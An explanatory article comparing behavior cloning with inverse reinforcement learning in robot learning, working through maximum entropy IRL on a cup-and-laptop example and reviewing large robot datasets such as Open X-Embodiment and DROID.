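# Large-Scale Behavior Cloning and Explicit Reward Inference in Robot Learning

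## What can a robot learn from a demonstration?

In imitation learning, a robot acquires a skill from examples of someone performing it. Engineers use this approach because showing a robot a task is often easier than programming it or having it learn by trial and error. Nobody can write out by hand what a robot should do in every situation. Trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous to people nearby, and it needs a numerical score for the robot to maximize. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, that such scores are hard to design and that a robot can exploit them in undesirable ways.

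Engineers can use the examples in two main ways. In behavior cloning, they train the robot to produce the same actions as the person. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they work backwards from the actions to a score that the person seems to have been maximizing, then have the robot maximize it. Most large robot projects since 2023 have used behavior cloning. *LEROBOT* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Hugging Face's open-source robot-learning library, describes cloning as increasingly common in work on robot foundation models, which are large models trained for many tasks and robot bodies. That choice leaves open whether such robots learn what their teachers intended or only how their teachers moved, and how much the difference hurts performance in scenes outside the training data.

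### What a recording contains

Robot demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer logs its sensor readings and commands. In one common setup, the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand, software reads its joint positions, and a "follower" arm copies them. Other setups track the operator's head, wrists and hands and show the scene through a virtual-reality headset. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the control interface limits what the operator can demonstrate.

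A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of observations and actions in which a person performs a task, usually by operating the robot. An *observation* is the sensor data from one moment, typically camera images and joint angles, and sometimes touch or force. An *action* is the command sent to the motors at that moment, such as a new target position for each joint. The whole sequence is a *trajectory*. In the data format that Cadene and colleagues describe, a dataset can hold several camera feeds, high-frequency sensor readings and a short text description of the task. That description is often the only record of the task's purpose, and it may be only half a dozen words long.

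A recorded demonstration leaves out a good deal of information. An image can show a cup's shape but leave its mass and surface friction uncertain, and the recording has no separate channel for the operator's reasons. Gao and colleagues recommend that datasets also include the outcome of each attempt and the reason it ended, because images and commands alone capture only part of an interaction.

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next; an observation gives a partial view of it. The *dynamics* are the rule, usually partly random, that produces the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* maps the robot's observations and any instruction to a probability distribution over actions. The robot uses the policy to choose an action, the dynamics produce a new state, the sensors provide a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

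The last piece is the *reward function*, a numerical score for states or actions whose total over time defines the goal of the task. A student exercise from Gammelli and colleagues shows how it differs from the dynamics. A drone has to cross a grid to its destination through a storm. The dynamics describe how it moves: it goes in the commanded direction, except that the storm may push it in a random direction, with a probability that rises towards the storm's center. The reward is −1 for every step the drone spends away from the destination and −100 if it runs out of fuel before arriving. Because the reward function doesn't specify a route, moving the storm changes the best route but not the reward function. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process.

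### Two questions about one recording

An engineer with a folder of demonstrations can ask of any scene, "What would this person do here?" Behavior cloning answers that question by supervised learning, the same technique that trains a network to label photographs. The training procedure adjusts the policy π to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, instruction)

Here oₜ is the observation at time step t, aₜ is the action the person took at that step, and the sum runs over every step of every demonstration. A step contributes 0 if the policy gave the person's action a probability of 1, about −0.7 if the probability was one half, and about −4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The sum therefore falls steeply when the policy assigns a very low probability to an action the person took. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that the observation may include a short history. Many systems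 instead minimize a simpler distance between predicted and recorded actions.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the policy that maximizes the sum matches the human's action distribution. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out that this standard objective gives every recorded state-action pair equal weight. The objective has no term for why the person acted, so each step of a careful detour counts as much as each step of an idle drift of the hand.

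The cloning objective has no term for success either. *Sim-to-Real Dynamic Object Manipulation on Conveyor Systems via Optimization Path Shaping* (2025) treats the expert demonstrations as a surrogate for the set of successful manipulations. This surrogate is usually decent but never perfect. In AutoRT, a system that proposes tasks for robots in unfamiliar surroundings, human teleoperators succeeded in 82% of their attempts, according to Gao and colleagues. Engineers can filter out the failures before training, but a person or a program has to judge which attempts failed, and that judgment comes from outside the cloning objective.

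The formula is appealing largely because it contains no reward, so nobody has to design one, and no dynamics, so nobody has to model how cups slide or cloth folds. But omitting the dynamics has a known drawback. Once the robot is acting, its small errors carry it into situations that the person never recorded, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. The usual remedy is to let the robot act, have the expert supply the right actions for the states it reached, and train again with the added data.

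The other question is "What was this person trying to achieve?" Reward inference covers any method that answers it by estimating a reward from human behavior or judgments. IRL is the form that uses demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. In words: find a score under which the person's way of acting does at least as well as every alternative. In notation, with πᴴ for the human's policy and V(π, R) for the total reward R that a policy π collects on average, the task is to find an R such that

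V(πᴴ, R) ≥ V(π, R) for every policy π.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this inequality, since every policy then collects the same total. Many less trivial rewards also satisfy it, so the demonstrations alone cannot identify the true one. Every practical method therefore adds a principle for choosing among them. Maximum entropy IRL, for instance, selects the explanation that assumes the least beyond the evidence. The engineer also needs the dynamics, either as a model or through practice on the robot or in simulation, to determine how much reward a policy would collect. Once a reward is chosen, the robot still has to find a policy that scores well under it.

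Inferring the expert's goal can be worth the extra effort because a goal carries over to new situations better than copied actions do. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Gammelli and colleagues illustrate it with a robot car that must learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's example routes. A behavior-cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and can fail at one the expert never visited. A reward learner might pick up that the expert favors roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can apply that preference to streets not in the examples. The argument also applies when the robot's body differs from the expert's, because an action that suits the expert may be wrong for a robot with a different reach or weight, even when the two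 share a goal.

The driving example is a good illustration, but it favors reward inference. Speed limits and stop signs are the right features for the task, and someone had to make them available to the learner. The example also assumes a clone that copies very literally. A network trained on data from thousands of intersections might well generalize to a new one without representing any goal, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

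### What the person left undone

A demonstration can also reveal what somebody refrained from doing. Gao and colleagues define a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it, and the constraints are harder to find in a recording. If an operator would never swing a knife past a colleague's face, the only evidence of that rule in the recordings is that no such swing appears. The instruction is unlikely to mention the rule, because people rarely state rules they assume everyone shares.

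An action's absence from demonstrations is weak evidence on its own, because the action may have been forbidden, useless, out of the arm's reach, or something the operator never considered. The absence becomes informative when the action would have served the goal well. If many demonstrators avoided an available and plainly shorter route, something other than the goal influenced their choice. Inverse constraint learning, a relative of IRL, compares demonstrations with behavior that would have served the goal better, and infers what demonstrators avoided or were not free to do. The task reward is usually already known.

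Behavior cloning learns what not to do only implicitly. An action that nobody took gets little probability in scenes that resemble the recorded ones, so the clone mostly avoids it there without representing a rule against it. This limitation is easier to see in corrections. When an operator takes control of a working robot, they may be pulling it back from a hazard or demonstrating how to finish the job, and a plain log of observations and actions does not distinguish the two. Gao and colleagues observe that these supply different learning signals, and that records should therefore keep the purpose of each intervention.

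### The cup and the laptop

In a hypothetical example, a robot has to carry a full cup across a table with a 35 cm wide laptop in the middle. Operators record 100 demonstrations, always with the laptop in the same place, and the instruction is only to get the cup to the other side.

| Route | Demonstrations | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the laptop | 60 | 2.0 m |
| Right of the laptop | 38 | 2.2 m |
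| Straight over the laptop | 2 | 1.5 m |

Most readers will see at once that the operators want the cup on the far side, prefer not to take longer than necessary, and do not want to spill coffee on the keyboard. They will also see that two of the operators were careless, in a hurry, or confident of their grip. The data contain only images, commands and a line of text, so these goals and explanations have to be inferred.

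A clone's network weights would store roughly the proportions in the middle column. Given the opening image and the instruction, the clone assigns most of the probability to commands that start the cup moving left, a good deal to those that start it moving right, and a little to those that take it straight ahead. The split matters only near the start. Once the cup is well to the left, nearly every recording that resembles the current image continues left, so the clone does too. It does not record path length or spilled coffee, and training treats the two crossings the same way as the other 98 recordings.

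A reward learner would use the same counts to infer how to score a path. Suppose its designers let the score depend on the path's length and on whether the cup passes above the laptop. The preference for left over right suggests that longer paths score lower. The straight path is the shortest of the three but is rarely chosen, which suggests that passing above the laptop lowers the score more than the extra length of a detour does. The learner stores a weight for each of the two factors and does not store the paths, which it can work out again from the weights and a map of the table. The two demonstrations that pass above the laptop somewhat reduce the estimated penalty for doing so, whereas a learner that looked for a strict rule, "never above the laptop", would have to treat them as mistakes.

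If both learners take their top-ranked routes in the recorded scene, both carry the cup to the left, and a test on that table would give them the same score. Now suppose somebody moves the laptop to the left, so that it lies across the old left-hand path and the middle is clear. The reward learner recalculates and takes the straight path, which is short and now free of electronics. The clone may also avoid the laptop, if its network happened to base the choice of route on where the laptop appears in the image. But the laptop never moved in training, so a network that based the choice on the table edge, or on the robot's own starting position, would have fitted all 100 demonstrations just as well, and a clone with that network would carry a full cup over the keyboard.

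The reward learner did better because its designers included the laptop in its reward features. If they had supplied "distance from the middle of the table" instead, the same 100 demonstrations would have taught it to avoid the middle, and it too would have gone left. A few demonstrations with the laptop somewhere else might expose either error, but another hundred with the laptop in its usual place would not.

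## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations, and what does that require?

Most methods for inferring a reward start with a guess, work out how someone pursuing that reward would behave, compare that behavior with the demonstrations, and correct the guess. Gammelli and colleagues describe a loop that updates the reward, then updates the policy to maximize it, and repeats until neither changes much. The methods differ mainly in how they represent the reward and how they compare the behavior with the demonstrations.

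### Maximum entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed a version of this loop to model the routes taxi drivers choose. The designer first lists *features*, measurable properties of a state such as the speed limit of a road or whether a cup is above a laptop. Adding up the features along a path gives the path's feature counts, f. The path's reward is a weighted sum of those counts, θ·f, and the method has to find the weights θ.

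It also needs a model of how people choose. Real demonstrators vary, so no reward will make all of their paths optimal. Ziebart and colleagues instead look for a probability distribution over paths whose average feature counts equal those in the demonstrations. Many distributions meet that condition. They take the one with the highest *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the condition allows, because any other choice would favor some paths for reasons that the features do not supply. When the dynamics have no randomness, that distribution is

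P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all available paths and makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. For random dynamics the paper multiplies this expression by the probability of each transition, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on what people choose.

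The best weights are those under which the recorded demonstrations are most probable. To find them, the algorithm starts anywhere and repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to a difference:

(average feature count in the demonstrations) − (average feature count in the paths that the current weights predict)

If the current weights predict more laptop crossings than the operators made, the algorithm lowers the weight on crossing. It stops adjusting the weights when the predictions match the demonstrations on every feature. If the dynamics have no randomness, the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

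### Weights for the cup and the laptop

The example of the table with the cup and the laptop is small enough to work through by hand. It has three routes and two features, which are length in meters and whether the route passes over the laptop. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts an average length of 1.90 m and a crossing rate of 33%. The operators averaged 2.07 m and crossed 2% of the time. The first adjustment therefore penalizes crossing, but it also slightly rewards length, because the operators' paths were longer than predicted. As the crossing penalty grows, the model shifts probability from the straight route to the two detours. Its average length then rises past 2.07 m, and the adjustment to the length weight changes sign, which corrects the initial error.

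The final weights follow directly from the counts. Left and right differ only by 0.2 m, so the penalty per meter is

ln(60/38) / 0.2 ≈ 2.28

Left is 0.5 m longer than straight, yet 30 times as many operators chose it. The penalty for passing over the laptop has to outweigh the extra half meter and account for that ratio as well:

ln(60/2) + 0.5 × 2.28 ≈ 4.54

Dividing one by the other, the operators behaved as if avoiding the laptop were worth about 2 m of extra carrying.

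Now the laptop moves onto the left-hand route. The weights stay the same, and only the features change.

| Route | Length | Over the laptop? | Reward | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.5 m | No | −3.4 | 83% |
| Right | 2.2 m | No | −5.0 | 17% |
| Left | 2.0 m | Yes | −9.1 | 0.3% |

The model now favors a route that only 2 of the 100 operators took. This result depends on the designer having chosen the laptop feature, and on another part of the system being able to find the laptop in the new scene and measure the three routes. If the designer had used "over the table's center" as the feature instead, the penalty would still be 4.54 and the fit would be identical, but the predictions after the move would remain 60% left, 38% right and 2% straight.

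The fitted weights are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. The model has two weights and only two independent proportions to explain, so a perfect fit was guaranteed. The length weight depends on 98 choices between left and right and has a standard error of about 1 per meter. If most operators found it easier to swing the arm left, that preference would appear in the model as a dislike of length. The laptop penalty depends on two crossings. If there had been none, increasing the penalty would always have improved the fit slightly, and the designer would have had to cap it or switch to a method for hard constraints.

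The inferred reward also depends on the assumed model of how people choose their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relationship between people's preferences and their behavior is very complex. Ziebart and colleagues give a case in which two reasonable models disagree. Three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them begin on the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A rival model, in which the driver chooses afresh at each junction, gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others. An observer who counted 50, 25 and 25 trips on these routes would infer a preference for the first route under Ziebart and colleagues' model, but no preference under the rival model. Mistakes and habits in real demonstrations make the choice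 of model matter more.

### Planning inside every update

Each adjustment to the reward weights requires the average feature counts under the current weights. Listing every path to compute them quickly becomes impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead make two sweeps over the states. The backward sweep starts from the possible endings and, for each state, sums the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that could follow. These sums give the probability of each action in each state. The forward sweep starts from the initial state and uses those probabilities to compute how often the person would visit each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and adding the results gives the predicted feature counts. Both sweeps must be repeated whenever the weights change.

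The procedure worked on a network of more than 300,000 road segments in and around Pittsburgh, using taxi data that covered over 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers. To save time, the researchers considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and tested the result on 7,403 trips kept out of training. The route predicted from a trip's start and destination overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival IRL model. A single set of weights served trips to many different destinations, which is more relevant to robots than the small gain over the rival model. However, every trip used the same road network and hand-chosen features.

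A robot arm has no such map, because its states are continuous and nobody has a complete table of what happens when a gripper touches a cloth. Reinforcement learning then replaces the two sweeps, and the robot practices, in simulation or for real, until it behaves well under the current reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that IRL methods commonly assume access to the dynamics and a potentially unlimited number of practice runs. Offline versions need no practice runs, but they cannot try behavior missing from the dataset.

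Behavior cloning needs no practice, while the amount needed for reward inference depends heavily on the method. Watson, Huang and Heess ran up to a million simulated steps in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* to learn lifting and pick-and-place from camera images. A real arm receiving 20 commands a second would need about 14 hours of continuous motion to take a million steps. Someone would also have to put the objects back after every attempt and replace anything the arm broke.

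### Replacing the features with a discriminator

Hand-written features are impractical when the input is a camera image. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces them with a *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the robot's. The robot receives a high reward for actions that the discriminator takes for the demonstrator's. Training alternates between the two networks: the discriminator looks for remaining differences, and the policy learns to remove them. Watson and colleagues write the general form of this contest as

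min over policies π, max over rewards r: (average r in the demonstrations) − (average r under π)

Maximum entropy IRL uses the same subtraction, but here r can be any function the network can represent. Alternating small updates also avoids a full round of reinforcement learning for every candidate reward, though the robot still has to practice throughout training.

GAIL produces a policy but may not leave a usable reward. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, even a perfect discriminator cannot distinguish their actions, so it gives every action the same score. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, therefore builds the discriminator from the policy's action probabilities and a separate reward network. Training the discriminator against the policy also trains the reward network, which engineers can keep afterwards.

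Adversarial training can be unstable. Watson and colleagues tested several adversarial and related methods on a simulated 27-dimensional robot hand that had to open a door and use a hammer, and the methods performed poorly. Starting two of the related methods from a cloned policy did not help much, because the initially random rewards quickly destroyed what the policy had learned.

A discriminator also does not show whether the laptop or the table's center matters, because either feature distinguishes the operators' behavior from the robot's equally well. Using a discriminator removes the designer's need to name the right feature, but also the opportunity to do so.

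### Why many rewards fit the same behavior

Varying the laptop's position would separate the laptop from the table's center, but even a learner that knew exactly what the person would do in every state couldn't identify a unique reward, because many rewards can make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterized the whole set of such rewards, which researchers now call the *feasible set*.

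Part of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the robot receives a bonus for every centimeter the cup moves towards the far side and pays it back for every centimeter in the other direction. All three routes start and end in the same places, so all three collect the same total bonus, and the ranking of routes stays the same. In general, one can pick any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and replace the reward R with

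R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the *discount factor*, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. A learner that recovers a shaped version of the true reward has therefore lost nothing that affects a robot's choices.

With the dynamics fixed, however, the ambiguity is wider, and the additional ambiguity can do harm. If operators never put the cup down near the table's edge, they may dislike the edge itself, or they may expect a cup there to fall. A reward that penalizes the edge and a reward that penalizes only broken cups can predict the same behavior. If somebody fits a raised rim around the table, the cup can no longer fall, and the two rewards lead to different actions. The demonstrations show that the operators avoided an action,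 but not how much of the penalty was immediate and how much came from the action's consequences.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how large this ambiguity is for a person who follows *entropy-regularized* control. Such a person maximizes reward plus a bonus, of size λ, for keeping their choices varied. Every reward that explains the policy π has the form

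R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

and v can be any function of the state at all. Counting unknowns shows why. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. The policy supplies only 400 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each state.

A robot that only has to match the demonstrator in the original setting does not need to identify the true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, two policies with the same average feature counts earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. The main reason to infer a reward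 is to let the robot act in new settings. There, the rewards in the feasible set can favor different behavior, even though they all explain the demonstrations.

### Narrowing the set, or choosing within it

Cao and colleagues also proved that the policies of two people who share a reward together determine it up to an added constant, provided the two act under sufficiently different dynamics or discount the future at different rates. In the table example, if the operators start using the edge once the rim is in place, they were worried about falling cups, and if they still avoid it, they dislike the edge itself. The theorem assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. When the policies are estimated from a limited number of demonstrations, two environments that are nearly alike may technically suffice and still give very inaccurate rewards.

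Varying the destinations, object positions and cup weights can help, as long as the changes distinguish between rewards that previously explained the demonstrations equally well. Watson and colleagues object that demonstrations from two suitably different environments are often unavailable, such as when someone is teaching one robot one task. This is true of much robot data, though moving a laptop between recordings takes almost no effort.

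When no more data are available, the designer has to choose a reward from the feasible set, the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they do this. Many methods pick any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A more cautious approach picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all the rewards that fit, but this can be overly conservative and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to use the *centroid*, the mean of all the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. They show that planning with the centroid gives the policy that does best on average across those rewards, and they derive a formula for the centroid.

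A crude form of averaging works in the cup example, with half of the 4.54 penalty placed on passing over the laptop and half on passing over the table's center. This reward fits the original 100 demonstrations as well as either of the others, because the two halves add up to the full penalty whenever the laptop is in the center. When the laptop moves left, the reward predicts that the cup goes right about 60% of the time, straight 30% and left 10%. The right-hand route is the longest, but it is acceptable whichever explanation is true.

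The average still depends on which rewards are included and how they are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli point out that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 seems neutral but favors some policies over others before any demonstrations are seen. They propose weightings without that bias, and have so far illustrated the method in numerical simulations. Averaging also can't add a missing feature, so if none of the rewards can depend on "laptop", their average can't either.

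### A clone's log-probabilities as a reward

Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula leaves R = λ log π(a|s). The logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities is therefore a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. A short calculation confirms it. Suppose a robot follows some other policy q under this reward, with the same bonus λ for variety. In each state it collects, on average,

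λ Σ q(a|s) [log π(a|s) − log q(a|s)]

with the sum running over the actions. This quantity is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals π. The robot can do no better than to copy the demonstrator.

Behavior cloning estimates π, so anyone with a clone that outputs probabilities already has a reward of this kind. If the demonstrator was pursuing a true reward R, and V(s) is the best total they could expect from state s, the two are related by

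λ log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the next states) − V(s)

In the environment where the demonstrations took place, the terms in V amount to potential-based shaping and do no harm. But they include an average over the next states that this environment's dynamics produce. A stronger arm or a rimmed table changes where an action leads, while the log-probabilities still reflect the old consequences. The reward then fails completely, because the calculation with q does not depend on the dynamics, so planning with this reward on a different robot, at the same λ, returns the original clone.

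In the cup example, adding up the log-probabilities along a route gives the logarithm of that route's share: −0.51 for left, −0.97 for right and −3.91 for straight. In the original scene, the rewards based on length and laptop are lower by 4.06 on all three routes, so both sets of rewards predict the original choices perfectly. If the laptop moves, the rewards based on length and laptop change with it, but the log-probabilities adapt only if the clone already does.

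Watson and colleagues built *coherent soft imitation learning* (2023) on this relationship. They first clone the demonstrations, then define the reward as the log-probability of an action under the clone minus its log-probability under a prior policy that treats all actions alike. Finally, they improve the clone by reinforcement learning. This step uses a smaller bonus for variety than the one that defined the reward, because with the same bonus there would be nothing to improve. The smaller bonus gives more weight to reaching states where the robot can go on acting like the demonstrator, which counteracts the tendency of cloned policies to drift away from familiar situations.

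In a familiar state, the intended reward is positive for demonstrated actions and negative for others. In an unfamiliar state, it should be zero for every action, because the demonstrations don't show which actions are better there. But an ordinary network's outputs are arbitrary outside the data, and in tests by Watson and colleagues they typically collapsed to the most extreme commands available. The researchers changed the network's final layers so that it approximately returns to the prior in unfamiliar states. Even then, a reward of zero cannot rank unfamiliar states. The inferred reward can draw the robot back to what the demonstrators did, but it cannot identify a better option that they never saw.

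One experiment shows the benefit in a small simulated world with one goal and one forbidden state. Behavior cloning and the new method both matched the expert's score of 1.237. The researchers then added random wind without retraining. The expert's score fell to 0.052, the new method's to 0.044, and the clone's to 0.002. The new method's policy had learned from the reward how to recover from a push. The researchers did not use the reward to plan again under the new conditions, so the experiment did not test whether the reward itself transfers.

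In manipulation tasks that end on success, the log-probability rewards were mostly positive, so a robot could collect more reward by staying active than by finishing. Watson and colleagues subtracted a constant to make the rewards negative, which favored finishing quickly. The method then learned simulated lifting, pick-and-place and nut assembly from up to 200 human demonstrations when it had direct access to object positions. From camera images, it learned only lifting and pick-and-place. The clone failed at nut assembly from images even with plenty of demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on the clone's reward did not make it succeed.

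## Why did large robot projects choose cloning after 2023?

In 2023, a collaboration of 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Behavior cloning could use these recordings as they were. IRL usually also needs practice runs, and reassembling all those robots and their surroundings to do them would have been impractical.

### A million episodes from 22 kinds of robot

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a common format. The collection held more than a million episodes (recorded attempts at a task) from single-armed, two-armed and four-legged robots. The researchers counted 527 skills, mostly variations on picking things up and putting them down.

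They then trained two policies on data from nine of the robots. RT-1-X is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 35 million adjustable parameters. RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters. It is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy built on a network that has already learned from images and text, mostly from the web. Both policies take camera images and a text instruction, and output a movement of the gripper. They tested the policies in 3,600 trials on six robots.

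RT-1-X beat the dataset creators' own method in four of the five tests on robots with little data of their own. Across the five, its average success rate was 50% higher than that of either the creators' methods or RT-1, the same network trained only on each robot's data. The results were less favorable for robots that already had plenty of data.

| Test | Creators' method | RT-1 | RT-1-X | RT-2-X |
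|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | not tested | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1-X did worse than RT-1 in all three tests. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning that the network was too small to absorb so much varied data. RT-2-X, which has about 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1, did better than RT-1 in only one of the three tests, although they conclude that it outperforms RT-1.

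A fairer test of pooling compares RT-2-X with RT-2, a model of the same size trained on the Google robot's data but not the other robots'. The researchers gave the Google robot tasks whose objects and skills appeared only in recordings of the WidowX arm. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. When they retrained RT-2-X without the main WidowX dataset, its success rate fell to 42.8%, so it had evidently learned from the other robot's recordings. Pooling made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%.

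### What the newer datasets record

For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) set out to record in more varied places. Over a year, 50 people at 13 institutions wheeled identical robot arms through 564 scenes in 52 buildings and recorded 76,000 successful episodes. These totaled 350 hours, or about 17 seconds per episode. Software chose each task at random from a list the operator had entered for the scene, so that operators wouldn't favor easy tasks. It also occasionally prompted them to move the robot, change the lighting, or add and remove objects. In tests on six tasks at four locations, training with DROID improved performance by an average of 20% over approaches that used existing large datasets.

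DROID records more than most collections. Each episode has three camera streams, depth measurements, the robot's state and commands, an operator ID and a mark for success or failure. The release includes about 16,000 failed episodes, which the headline total excludes. None of these fields records why the operator chose one movement over another or what they took care to avoid. Crowd workers wrote the language instructions afterwards, up to three per episode, so an instruction may describe what the arm appeared to do rather than what the operator intended.

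For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute's LBM team combined 545 hours of its own demonstrations with about 1,150 hours of outside data, mostly collected by other laboratories. Some of the outside episodes had no instruction, and the team labeled those "do something useful". Khazatsky and colleagues list several earlier datasets in which scripts or learned controllers, rather than people, produced some or all of the motion. Behavior cloning can use scripted movements as readily as human ones, but an IRL method that treated the script as a person would infer preferences that nobody held.

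Since then, companies have assembled far larger private collections. Generalist, a robotics company, trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction data, according to a short item on longform.social. Others have started to use video from cameras people wear while working with their hands. Software estimates the wearer's hand movements, which serve as the actions to imitate. *EgoStudy* (2026) describes both human and robot actions by wrist motion and fingertip position, so one network can learn from both. *EgoScale* (2026), a project led by NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of such video, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that another project, Dyna-2, used a million hours.

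These projects often measure progress by validation loss, the error in predicting actions from recordings held out of training. In *EgoScale*, the loss fell by about the same amount each time the hours of video grew by a given factor. *IronMind* (2026), from the carmaker XPENG's robotics division, found a similar trend between 250 and 10,000 hours of human and robot data. A lower loss means closer imitation, but not necessarily more completed tasks. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that action error on held-out recordings often failed to track performance on a real robot. The stronger result in *EgoScale* is that pretraining on human video raised a robot hand's average success rate by 54% over no pretraining.

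Human video doesn't record reasons either, although it can show more of what a person was doing. *EgoStudy* found that complete episodes, which show how an activity ends, and detailed captions both helped lower prediction error on robot data.

### Why cloning suited these recordings

In cloning, the correct output for every training example is known before training starts and stays the same throughout. RT-1-X divides each part of a movement into 256 possible values and learns to pick the recorded one, using the same kind of loss that trains language models to predict the next word. In IRL, by contrast, the behavior being compared with the demonstrations changes with every update to the reward.

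Cloning also doesn't require any robot to move during training. If a learner had to practice under each candidate reward in DROID's scenes, researchers would have to return to 52 buildings or create hundreds of simulations.

The same problem appears when engineers combine data from different robots. O'Neill and colleagues reduced each action to seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening, but did not standardize what the numbers meant across datasets. They could be positions in one dataset and speeds in another, so the same seven numbers could produce very different motions on two robots. A cloned policy can still work if the images reveal which robot it is controlling. IRL would need a separate model of the dynamics, or separate practice, for every kind of robot. The robots could then share the inferred reward, but it would still be inferred from the movements of particular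 arms.

Cloning can also build directly on pretrained vision-language models. RT-2-X writes an action as a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", so engineers can keep training the model to predict text. O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining on a 5-billion-parameter version. When they started from a web-trained model, it succeeded on 48.7% of the tasks that needed skills from another robot and 47% of those with unfamiliar objects and places. When they started from random weights, the success rates were 0% and 1%. Engineers can also build a reward model on a vision-language model, but they would then still have to train a policy.

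These reasons all concern cost and convenience. The RT-X, DROID and Toyota experiments show how far cloning improves with more data. They were not designed to compare cloning with reward inference, so they cannot show which method would have learned more from the same recordings.

### More places or more demonstrations?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* examined the number of demonstrations separately from the variety of places and objects in them. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Their main experiments used two tasks, pouring water into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad, with a separate policy for each. In one experiment, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different object in each place. They trained policies on different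 portions of this data and tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task, and software randomly chose which policy to run in each trial to limit bias.

Let *N* be the number of training places, each with its own object. The shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

1 − score ≈ β*N*^α

where α is negative, so each doubling of *N* removes about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, scores leveled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total, or 50 per place. Following that recipe, the researchers collected data for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in one afternoon with four people. Across all four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in new places.

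One would expect this from the table with the cup and the laptop. But each curve is based on only six values of *N*, and the prediction that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 places is still untested. Every trial also used the task the policy was trained on, and a policy can pour water in any kitchen without representing why someone wants water in a mug.

### Toyota's test of large behavior models

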